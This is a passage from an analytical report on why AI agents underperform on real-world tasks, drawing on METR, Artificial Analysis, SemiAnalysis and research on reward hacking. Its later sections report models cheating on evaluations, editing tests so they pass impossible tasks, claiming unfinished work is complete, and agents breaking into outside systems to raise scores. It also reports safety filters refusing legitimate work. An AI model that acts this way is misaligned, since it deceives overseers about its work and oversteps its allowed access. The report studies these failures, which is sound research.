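| Broad knowledge and reasoning | 62.5% | 62.3% | 62.9% |

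The researchers included the last four tests to find out whether the model forgot earlier skills, and self-distillation harmed those skills slightly less than GRPO did. The table also helps check whether the training transferred to other tasks. Accuracy on the training problems rose by 21 points, while the average on the other tests fell by about one point. Better feedback and denser credit helped the model learn the practised task but did little for its other skills.

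The method also depends on the model already being able to work out what an error message implies, because the model is teaching itself. It helped larger models most, and did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Learning before the first success

Written feedback can help even before the model has solved a problem. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine programming problems for which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation using feedback found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated attempts without feedback and 35.6% for a continuing conversation in which the model saw earlier feedback. To reach a 22% chance of success, self-distillation needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative.

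This is consistent with the failure of step scores in the network task. Those scores depended on completed attempts, whereas an error message can describe a mistake even if every attempt fails. The programming problems were also solvable, because the researchers kept only those that at least one method solved.

The comparison with the conversation is relevant to the retention version of the feedback account. Both methods used feedback from earlier attempts, but self-distillation stored its effect in the model's internal settings, while the conversation kept it as text. The conversation reached its length limit after about 1,000 attempts and then dropped its oldest feedback, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The result suggests that changing a model during use can help it keep what it learns, at least on one problem, but it doesn't show that the model would apply the lesson to a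 different task later.

### Why checkable answers are not dense rewards

An answer is checkable if a grader can reliably tell whether it is right. A reward is dense if the model receives scores during an attempt as well as at the end. A task can have either property without the other.

| How the grader decides | One score at the end | Scores along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Compare a mathematics answer with the key | Check every line of a formal proof |
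| Judgement | Ask a client about the finished report | Ask an editor about each paragraph |

A process reward model makes rewards denser, but its scores are predictions, so it can misjudge a step, and a model may learn to exploit its mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing these predictions with automatic checks. Each operation in a program declares the types of input and output it allows, and software checks every step against that declaration, so people don't have to label the steps. But a result can have the right form without being useful. For example, software can confirm that a step returned a date, but not that it was the date of the right meeting.

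Checkable answers let developers run huge numbers of practice attempts without paying someone to judge each one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some evidence that this affects the speed of progress. It examined four measures of ability, using data mostly from 2023 onward. Progress had sped up on three: a general index of benchmark results, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of task that models complete half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. The best fit used separate trends for models that reason at length before answering and those that don't. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast.

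All three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much, because laboratories have deliberately targeted these fields and answers in them are easy to check automatically. The pattern fits the view that RL works best with reliable graders, but other causes could also explain it. Reasoning models brought heavier use of RL and more computing power for each answer at about the same time. Targeting these fields could also raise scores in the way the test-targeting account describes.

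The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it is also scored automatically. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on this setup, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. If the lack of acceleration is real, rapid progress requires developers to train on similar tasks as well as having checkable answers.

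Models have improved quickly in mathematics and programming, where standard RL methods rely largely on final scores, so a lack of step scores can't by itself explain why they lag on other work. A missing or incomplete grader may be the greater obstacle. In the dinner-planning task, scoring every restaurant search and message would make the reward denser, but it would not teach the model to allow for the school pick-up unless the grader checked for that.

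## Observations of models doing real work

Researchers can use open-source software projects to compare a grader with the people whose judgement it replaces, because developers write automatic tests for these projects and maintainers decide which changes to merge. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave them to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which couldn't see the original developers' tests.

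The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

| Defect | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
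| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these defects. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, a third of the time the original work took. These are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects, and four attempts are too few for reliable percentages. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software.

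A model that can write a working function can usually also describe it, so the missing documentation may not be a capability failure. The agent had instructions to implement the task fully, and the projects' standards were public, but nobody gave it a checklist. METR thinks a reminder might easily fix each defect, and that the difficulty is meeting every standard in one attempt. It also suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples could close part of the gap.

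METR expected some gap like this because RL for programming relies on automatic checks, so models should do best at what those checks can measure. This explanation is close to the test-targeting account, but the target is anything a test can check rather than a particular benchmark.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison with real maintainers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

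The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and accepted only 68% of them, though the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores on average. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

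The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good change from a model as one from a person. As a second check, METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer considered it at least about 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human solutions met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their SWE-bench scores. Maintainers' pickiness about final details therefore can't explain the whole gap.

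Maintainers rejected some changes for their style and others because they failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code. The proportions of these failures varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, so models with similar test scores can differ in how usable their code is.

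Several details of the method affect the size of the gap. The reviewers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models, but had no access to the automatic checks they would normally use. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the benchmark's tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found only one where the tests rejected a good change. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench found faulty tests much more often, though only among tasks its models tended to fail. If the tests reject many good changes, the gap is smaller than METR's estimate.

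The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't pass review. A second attempt with the maintainer's comments would show how much of the gap comes from lack of feedback.

The gap may be growing, because acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But that difference was much smaller and statistically uncertain when METR included only models that led the benchmark when they were released.

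The first study's result of zero out of 15 is hard to compare with the second study's result of about half because the tasks were very different. The original human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average in the first study and about 17 in the second.

### Length and messiness

Task length alone can't explain the first study's result. In an earlier METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of the tasks that take people an hour. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, it should then complete about 41% of tasks that take 1.3 hours, which is close to the 38% that METR measured with automatic tests on the two projects. METR concluded that these tasks were no harder than its usual ones when it judged only the core function. The score fell to zero when reviewers also judged documentation, testing and style.

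The earlier study also examined what besides length makes a task difficult. The researchers listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for agents than a tidy test, and scored each task's "messiness" by counting how many it had. These features included surroundings that change during the task, irreversible mistakes, a need to look for information, and unclear criteria for judging the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, but their success rates had risen at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks.

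The main limit of this analysis is its narrow range of task scores. The average task scored about 3 points out of 16 and none scored above 8, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper might score from 9 to 15. Counting points also gives every feature equal weight, though some probably matter more than others. A task where one mistake ruins everything may be much harder than one with three minor complications.

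### Office work spread across thousands of files

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test of longer office projects in June. Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models, built the test with specialists from firms such as Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group. It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects that last several weeks, covering data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. The agent has to produce documents such as financial models and board presentations from information scattered through nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict one another.

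Each task has a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The best model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. Submissions were also compared in pairs to rate the quality of their analysis and presentation.

Part of that low figure comes from strict scoring, as in ShellBench. This effect can be large. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, GPT-5.5 met about 77% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 25% of tasks, according to Surge AI, which made the test and sells training data to AI developers. The best all-criteria score has since reached 33.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*. But strictness can't fully explain the AA-Briefcase result, because on 31 of its 91 tasks no model met more than half of the criteria.

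Missing context also explains only part of the result. For each criterion, Artificial Analysis identified the fewest files a model had to read to meet it. The stronger models failed about 45% of criteria even when the prompt contained everything they needed, and about 60% when they had to read five or more files. Finding and combining information therefore seems to matter, though criteria that need more files may also require harder reasoning.

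Weaker models most often failed by overlooking relevant files, handing in unusable documents or producing nothing. For stronger models, a larger share of failures came from unmet requirements, some stated in the task and others buried in the files. Mistakes in analysis and formatting remained common among models of every level. These are shares of each group's failures, so a larger share needn't mean more errors. For example, 20 missed requirements would be a quarter of one group's 80 errors but half of a better group's 40.

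The models that scored highest for presentation looked at their finished pages far more often before submitting them. Claude Fable 5 checked its pages about 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 about 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged about 0.1 and so submitted many files without looking at them. This fits the practice version of the feedback account, since a model that hasn't learned to inspect its work can't correct the flaws it would have seen. But stronger models may be better at both layout and checking. Requiring every model to look at its pages would help separate the two explanations.

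Agents in the test could take up to 500 turns per task, but even Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models that took the most, averaged only about 88. Artificial Analysis found no strong link between the number of turns and performance.

Later models have overtaken Claude Fable 5. On 3 December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* table with an Elo rating of 1811, compared with 1653 for Claude Opus 5. Elo ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't show how often Sonnet 5.5 meets every criterion.

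Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in the company's main index, which gives developers a reason to train on similar tasks. The AA-Briefcase tasks are private, so models can't easily memorise them. But a public example shows how the projects and grading work, and developers could imitate both.

### More industries and harder tasks

A test led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covered a wider range of jobs. Popular models scored below 25% on tasks from more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026). University researchers have less commercial interest in the result than a company does, although any new benchmark gets more attention if leading models fail it. Because the test was so broad, weakness in one or two occupations is unlikely to explain the low scores. However,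 the test doesn't separate the effects of poor coverage and difficulty, because a demanding task in an uncommon job is both rare and hard.

SemiAnalysis chose a narrower set of fields for GDPx, which it released in November. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields where the best models earn the most, so they included chip design, trading and law but left out government, real estate and insurance. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster.) The test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0%, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. If each field has about the same number of tasks, solving one more task adds about half a point, so the top two models were about two tasks apart.

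The Turkish technology site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies created the tasks. These start-ups benefit from low scores, which suggest that AI companies need more training data in the start-ups' fields. SemiAnalysis also wanted a test that current models would mostly fail. A score of 12% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the ordinary work in these fields a model can do.

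Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Each finance task puts the agent in a simulated business deal, such as a fund buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, according to Under30CEO. Tasks in these two fields are normally graded as pass or fail, so a nearly complete answer gets the same score as a blank one. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) switched to partial credit in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* to get more information about the two fields.

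Some low scores come from safety filters rather than a lack of skill. These filters block certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. When SemiAnalysis left out these three fields, Astra moved from third place to first. For a user who needs the blocked work, a refusal is as unhelpful as a lack of skill, but more training on the subject wouldn't stop the model from refusing.

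On 26 November, Kan and colleagues reported scores of 19.3% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. The leading score had risen about seven points in less than four weeks. This is strong evidence against any claim that models can't do such work, but it isn't clear how much of the gain carries over to jobs outside the test, because the firms that supplied the tasks also sell practice tasks, and AI developers could have bought similar ones.

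The pattern of scores across fields is more informative than the average. Opus 5.5 led in chip and hardware design, while Astra led in materials science and in work on AI systems that improve themselves. Kan and colleagues found that models from the same family sometimes had very similar strengths and weaknesses. If scores depended only on task difficulty, every developer's models should do worst in the same fields. The similarities within families suggest that the developer's choice of training data or methods also matters, which is consistent with both coverage and test-targeting. With roughly 19 tasks per field, though, some of these patterns could be due to chance.

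These tests also measure something different from OpenAI's older GDPval, which covers 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, an expert chooses the better of two documents, one by a model and one by a person, without knowing which is which. Unlike GDPx, GDPval puts all the necessary details in the prompt. Its grading is also uncertain, because human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on one set of judgements, according to SemiAnalysis as reported by Under30CEO. Preferring one document to another also doesn't show that either is good enough to use.

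### Research that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

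Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The outcome suggests that the ability to write code and run experiments isn't enough to produce acceptable research. But the study had only two cases, and authors who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. Reviewers who hadn't worked on either paper would judge more independently.

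OpenAI has data on more research work, though from its own laboratory. In September 2026, it announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

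A success rate that includes human help can't be compared directly with one from a test in which the agent works alone. It also combines different kinds of help. Supplying a password or a fact missing from the instructions makes up for missing context, while pointing out that the agent has spent two hours on a mistaken idea makes up for poor judgement or a failure to learn from results. A count of interventions by type would therefore be more useful than the total.

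### Whether developers can simulate most jobs

The journalist Lee (2026) argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that progress depends on how well developers can recreate a job for training. Roboticists call it a sim-to-real gap when a skill learned in simulation fails in the real world. The company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk, and the skill worked on a real robot without adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because the hammer moves in the hand, and a small error in the simulated forces can teach the robot a technique that works only in simulation.

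Lee applies the same distinction to office work. A board game has exact rules, so a program can improve by playing millions of games against itself. Programming languages also have exact rules, and software can check proofs written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Most other professions involve clients, colleagues and events that nobody knows how to simulate accurately. Developers can instead pay people to create examples or let an imperfect system learn on the job, but both are slower and more expensive. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt most professions in 2027 or 2028, although many people expect it to.

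His argument combines the coverage and feedback accounts, because a model that can't practise with realistic people gets too few examples of their reactions and too little experience responding to them. It also fits the rapid progress in mathematics and programming.

However, most of the failures in AA-Briefcase and GDPx happened in simulated workplaces, where no live client changed her mind while the agent worked. Developers who can simulate a deal with thousands of files well enough to test a model can also build similar deals for practice. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that developers have already extended RL to fields such as healthcare and finance, though they have to build most of the tasks from scratch, which takes a lot of labour. Lee's argument can therefore explain failures in work that developers can simulate only until they have built enough practice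 tasks.

Lee could reply that these tests leave out the hardest part of the job, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean a model could replace an analyst. An archive of old emails doesn't react when the agent sends a tactless message. A second model could play the client, but the agent might learn habits from its errors that fail with real clients, just as training with an inaccurate simulated hammer leads to habits that fail with a real one. Researchers could test this by training an agent with simulated clients and measuring whether it also improves with real ones.

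Programming fits Lee's argument less well than he suggests. A computer runs a program in training much as it would at work, but about half of the changes that passed the tests in METR's follow-up would not have satisfied the maintainers. The simulated computer was accurate, but the grader left out much of what maintainers wanted. This kind of gap may be easier to close. METR suggests that language models might learn to judge softer qualities such as documentation, which would make the gap less likely to be a lasting barrier. Developers also now have a benchmark for this. Cognition's FrontierCode, which Artificial Analysis includes in its tests, grades agents on whether a maintainer would merge their code.

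### Matching the failures to the accounts

None of these observations involved changing a model's training, so they can show which account a failure fits but not what caused it. The table also lists explanations outside the five accounts that could explain the same result.

| Recorded failure | Account it fits best | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Working code without adequate tests or documentation (METR, 2025) | Test-targeting, if training rewarded only what automatic tests check | Missing context, because nobody listed the standards; strict scoring, because one defect was enough to fail |
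| Maintainers reject code that passes the tests (METR, 2026) | Test-targeting; also feedback, if comments would have led to a good second attempt | Strict scoring, since maintainers rejected 32% of the human solutions too |
| Requirements missed across many files (Artificial Analysis) | Difficulty, or too little practice at searching | Missing context and strict scoring |
| Pages submitted without inspection (Artificial Analysis) | Feedback, practice version | Weaker models may also be worse at layout |
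| Zeros in finance and law (Kan and colleagues) | Coverage or difficulty | Strict scoring and length |
| Research results rejected by the papers' authors | Coverage, if training held few examples of good research judgement | Strict or partial judges; length |
| People stepping in during research tasks of four to eight hours | Feedback, sparse reward or difficulty | Missing context and length |

The METR results are stronger evidence for test-targeting than the other results, because METR judged the same code by two standards. The model, the task and its length stayed the same, so only the change of standard could lower the score. This doesn't prove that training on automatic checks caused the models to neglect documentation and style. They may have neglected them because nobody asked for them, and running the same agents again with a written list of each project's standards would be an easy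 way to test this.

None of these tests gives much direct support to the sparse-reward account. Both it and the difficulty account predict more failures on longer tasks, and a person who gets eight hours of work wrong may have made a single mistake in the first ten minutes. Records of where each attempt first went wrong would be more useful than final scores.

This kind of work has barely tested the retention version of the feedback account. AA-Briefcase comes closest because its tasks follow one another through the same simulated project. But models start each task afresh, without their earlier submissions, so the test can't show whether an agent that makes a mistake in the first week would avoid repeating it in the third.

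## How capability failure relates to reward hacking

A low score doesn't show whether an agent was unable to do the work or could have done it but submitted something else. A high score is also ambiguous, because it may come from reward hacking.

Reward hacking and capability failure are related in four ways. A hack can hide a lack of skill by raising the score, or be mistaken for a lack of skill when a model that could do the work delivers something that only seems finished. A habit that earned rewards in training can cause failures in settings where it no longer works. And a weak grader that scores only the final result can encourage hacks while teaching the model too little of the skill.

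### How much cheating changes a score

In a June evaluation, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. The test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the time horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts those attempts.

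| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates differ so much because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if they are left out and 80% if they count as successes.

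The usual rule counts cheating attempts as failures. This assumes the model would have failed without cheating, which may understate its ability. Excluding these attempts assumes the model would have done as well as in its other attempts, which is probably too generous if models cheat most on tasks they find hard. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

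METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer points out that 11.3 hours is about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

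### Work that only looks finished

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described a different problem in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. His account draws mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 often left out parts of the work and then claimed to have finished. Its summaries listed what it had done at length and played down or omitted what it hadn't. It was most likely to skip difficult parts that software couldn't easily check.

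In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program runs several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it hadn't.

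Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor incentives in RL. If a grader can't easily check part of a task, an attempt that skips this part without mentioning it may score higher than one that tries and visibly fails. Training then reinforces both skipping the part and not mentioning it. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it is a loose collection of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging the work.

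Greenblatt also warns that some of his examples may reflect a lack of ability. When a model drops a difficult constraint, for instance, it may not understand why the constraint matters, or it may simply not check. Opus 4.6 left work unfinished less often than Opus 4.5, but he attributes most of this improvement to its larger context window, which holds a million tokens instead of 200,000 and so let the model do more before it reached the point where it tended to stop.

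Greenblatt's experience isn't typical, because he often gives models work that is hard to check and lets agents run for a long time without supervision. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with frequent human contact, so his account can't show what share of failures have this cause. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems would be much smaller on comparable tasks within a year, but expected them to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

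### Skill without the right goal

A simple video game provides a clear example of a habit that works in training and fails elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random reachable places.

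The agent still got past the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right rather than to get the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

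The agent didn't hack its reward in training either, because it earned every reward by collecting the coin, as its designers wanted. The grader was correct, but the training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer one goal over the other.

The success rate alone can make such an agent look better than it is, because it will pick up some coins by accident while running to the right. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and an agent with standard training got it only 3.63 percentage points more often. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A 59% success rate would therefore be poor evidence that it was trying to get the coin.

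More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins elsewhere. Similarly, to fix the planted shortcuts in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the training data needed cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

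Greenblatt suspects that language models have acquired similar habits. Opus 4.5 often declared its work finished just before it ran out of context. If training penalised long attempts, or failed those that exceeded the limit, stopping early would have earned more reward. In a harness that summarises the conversation and lets the model continue, this habit leaves work unfinished without any benefit.

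The program conversion required changing the old tests, but the model may also have avoided doing so because training had punished such changes as cheating. Greenblatt is guessing about Anthropic's training in both cases, but the second case shows how a measure against reward hacking could cause a failure.

### Fixed habits and flexible pursuit of reward

In 2026, a pseudonymous blogger who uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day distinguished between two effects of RL. It can leave a model with fixed habits, which the model repeats whatever the circumstances. It can also teach a model to pursue reward flexibly, by working out what would score well in each case and doing it. New evidence should change the flexible behaviour but not the habits.

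The blogger's example of a habit is Claude Fable 5's mannered writing style, which a grader probably rewarded in training. The model can accurately explain why a particular user dislikes the style, but then keeps using it. The blogger also counts the problems Greenblatt describes as habits, because they continued even when they obviously didn't please him.

Models can also behave more flexibly. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke into outside organisations' computer systems, apparently to get better scores. The blogger wondered why Sol, which had often cheated in METR's tests, never seemed to cheat in everyday use. One possible explanation is that models recognise situations that resemble graded tasks and pursue a high score only there, much as a person might try to work out what examiners want at school but not do the same at work.

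The blogger had noticed something similar in informal trials. A model given a numerical score to maximise found solutions that exploited flaws in the scoring, but it did better work when it received the same criteria as a description of what the user wanted.

A commenter suggested that supervision could explain the contrast instead. The blogger mostly worked in short exchanges with frequent corrections, while Greenblatt's agents and those in evaluations often ran alone for hours. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by independently varying how long the agents work unsupervised and whether there is a score.

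The blogger also observed that successive models had become better at software design, which no simple test can verify. This suggested that skills learned through RL spread further than the accompanying bad habits. One of the researchers behind the belief experiments described below replied that laboratories commonly use models both to write rubrics, or lists of criteria, and to grade answers against them. Developers may therefore have trained models on software design directly. If so, the improvement is weak evidence that skills transfer from checkable tasks. It would still show that training can improve hard-to-check work, at least when the rubric covers enough of what makes a design good.

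### How one grader can cause both problems

Suppose a model solves a difficult task legitimately in 2% of attempts and tricks the grader in another 10%. A grader that checks only the final result rewards both, so five of every six rewarded attempts are hacks. Training on these rewards makes the hacks more common and gives the model few real solutions to learn from. The model may then fail wherever the hack doesn't work.

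On an easier task, the model might solve the problem in 50% of attempts and exploit a flaw in the grader in 1%. About 98% of the rewarded attempts would be real solutions. The same flaw therefore does the most harm near the limit of a model's ability. This is also where RL can extend a skill most, as Zhang and colleagues found with arithmetic problems, so developers can't avoid the problem simply by choosing easy tasks.

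A grader can make hacking the only way to earn a reward. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an openly speculative essay on why models keep hacking, cites SWE-bench Verified, where 18.8% of the tasks OpenAI audited had tests for features the description didn't request. A model trained on such a task might get no reward for following the description and learn to look for hidden requirements instead.

According to the essay, a model that gets stuck also has nothing to gain from answering "I can't do this" if its training environment never rewards that answer. Developers can add impossible tasks, such as editing a file that doesn't exist, and reward the model for reporting the problem. But if the problem is always quick to find, the model may learn to admit defeat early in an attempt and never after hours of work. The author has no direct evidence of how common such environments are.

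This account predicts that models will persist too long, whereas Greenblatt saw them stop too early. Both habits could still have the same cause. If an honest report of failure gets no reward, a model may do better by forcing a pass where it can, or by claiming success where nobody checks closely.

Removing hacked solutions from the training data may not fully solve the problem. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it could write special code for faulty tests. They kept only the solutions without such code and trained a model on them, leaving out the instruction. That model still hacked much more often than the baseline. The reasoning behind the solutions may have passed on the tendency, and a better grader of final results would miss this because the solutions themselves contained no hacks.

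### Asking whether the work is finished

Asking a model about its work is one way to tell whether it was unable to do a task or just didn't do it. When Greenblatt asked whether a model had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. In another case, a model had built a set of questions that gave away part of the reasoning needed to answer them. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model presented a neat sample without mentioning a problem, but when he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

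These answers show that the models could recognise the problem, but not that they had done so before the question prompted them to check. They also don't show that the models could have done the work properly. In the program conversion, the model correctly said that it hadn't finished, but still didn't finish when Greenblatt told it to remove the old versions.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues where there were none, and it repeatedly asked him where the issue was. Testers could allow for this by asking the same question about finished and unfinished work and comparing the answers. Li and colleagues used pairs of questions in a similar way to measure selectivity.

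Models also sometimes claim to have done work that they haven't done. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Greenblatt required Opus 4.5 to state that it had worked through a checklist before it could stop, and the statement was sometimes false. A model's admission that its work is unfinished is therefore more informative than a claim that the work is complete.

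### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

If a task has no honest solution, any pass must come from cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks from two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input.

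Agents were told to follow the written task over the tests and not to modify the tests. They could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. The cheating rate is the pass rate, so the ideal score is zero. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are smaller and involve a single file.

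How often the models cheated depended heavily on their instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with two looser prompts. With the strictest prompt, which told them to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to their performance on the original, solvable tasks.

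Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and ask for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The results for the two OpenAI models fit the idea that models cheat partly because they have no acceptable way to report that they are stuck.

Letting agents retry after feedback, instead of submitting only once, raised the average pass rate across all the models on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. A higher score after feedback is therefore not always a sign of learning, since some of the gain may come from models that give up on an honest solution and try to satisfy the tests in another way.

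Impossible tasks show how a model behaves when honest work can't succeed, but not how often it would cheat on a hard task that it could solve. A low cheating rate is also ambiguous, because a weak model might score near zero simply by failing to find a way to cheat. More capable models generally cheated more in this test, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues also tested how well other models could detect cheating from records of the attempts. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. On ordinary tasks, undetected cheats count as successes, so if METR missed some of the cheating, even METR's lowest estimate for Sol could be too high.

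### Changing what a model believes about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether models act on what they think a grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. This includes behaviour that isn't reward hacking, since a model may follow the grader's wishes without cheating. It also excludes some hacks, because a model can learn a narrow trick without thinking about graders.

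Simply telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by further training:

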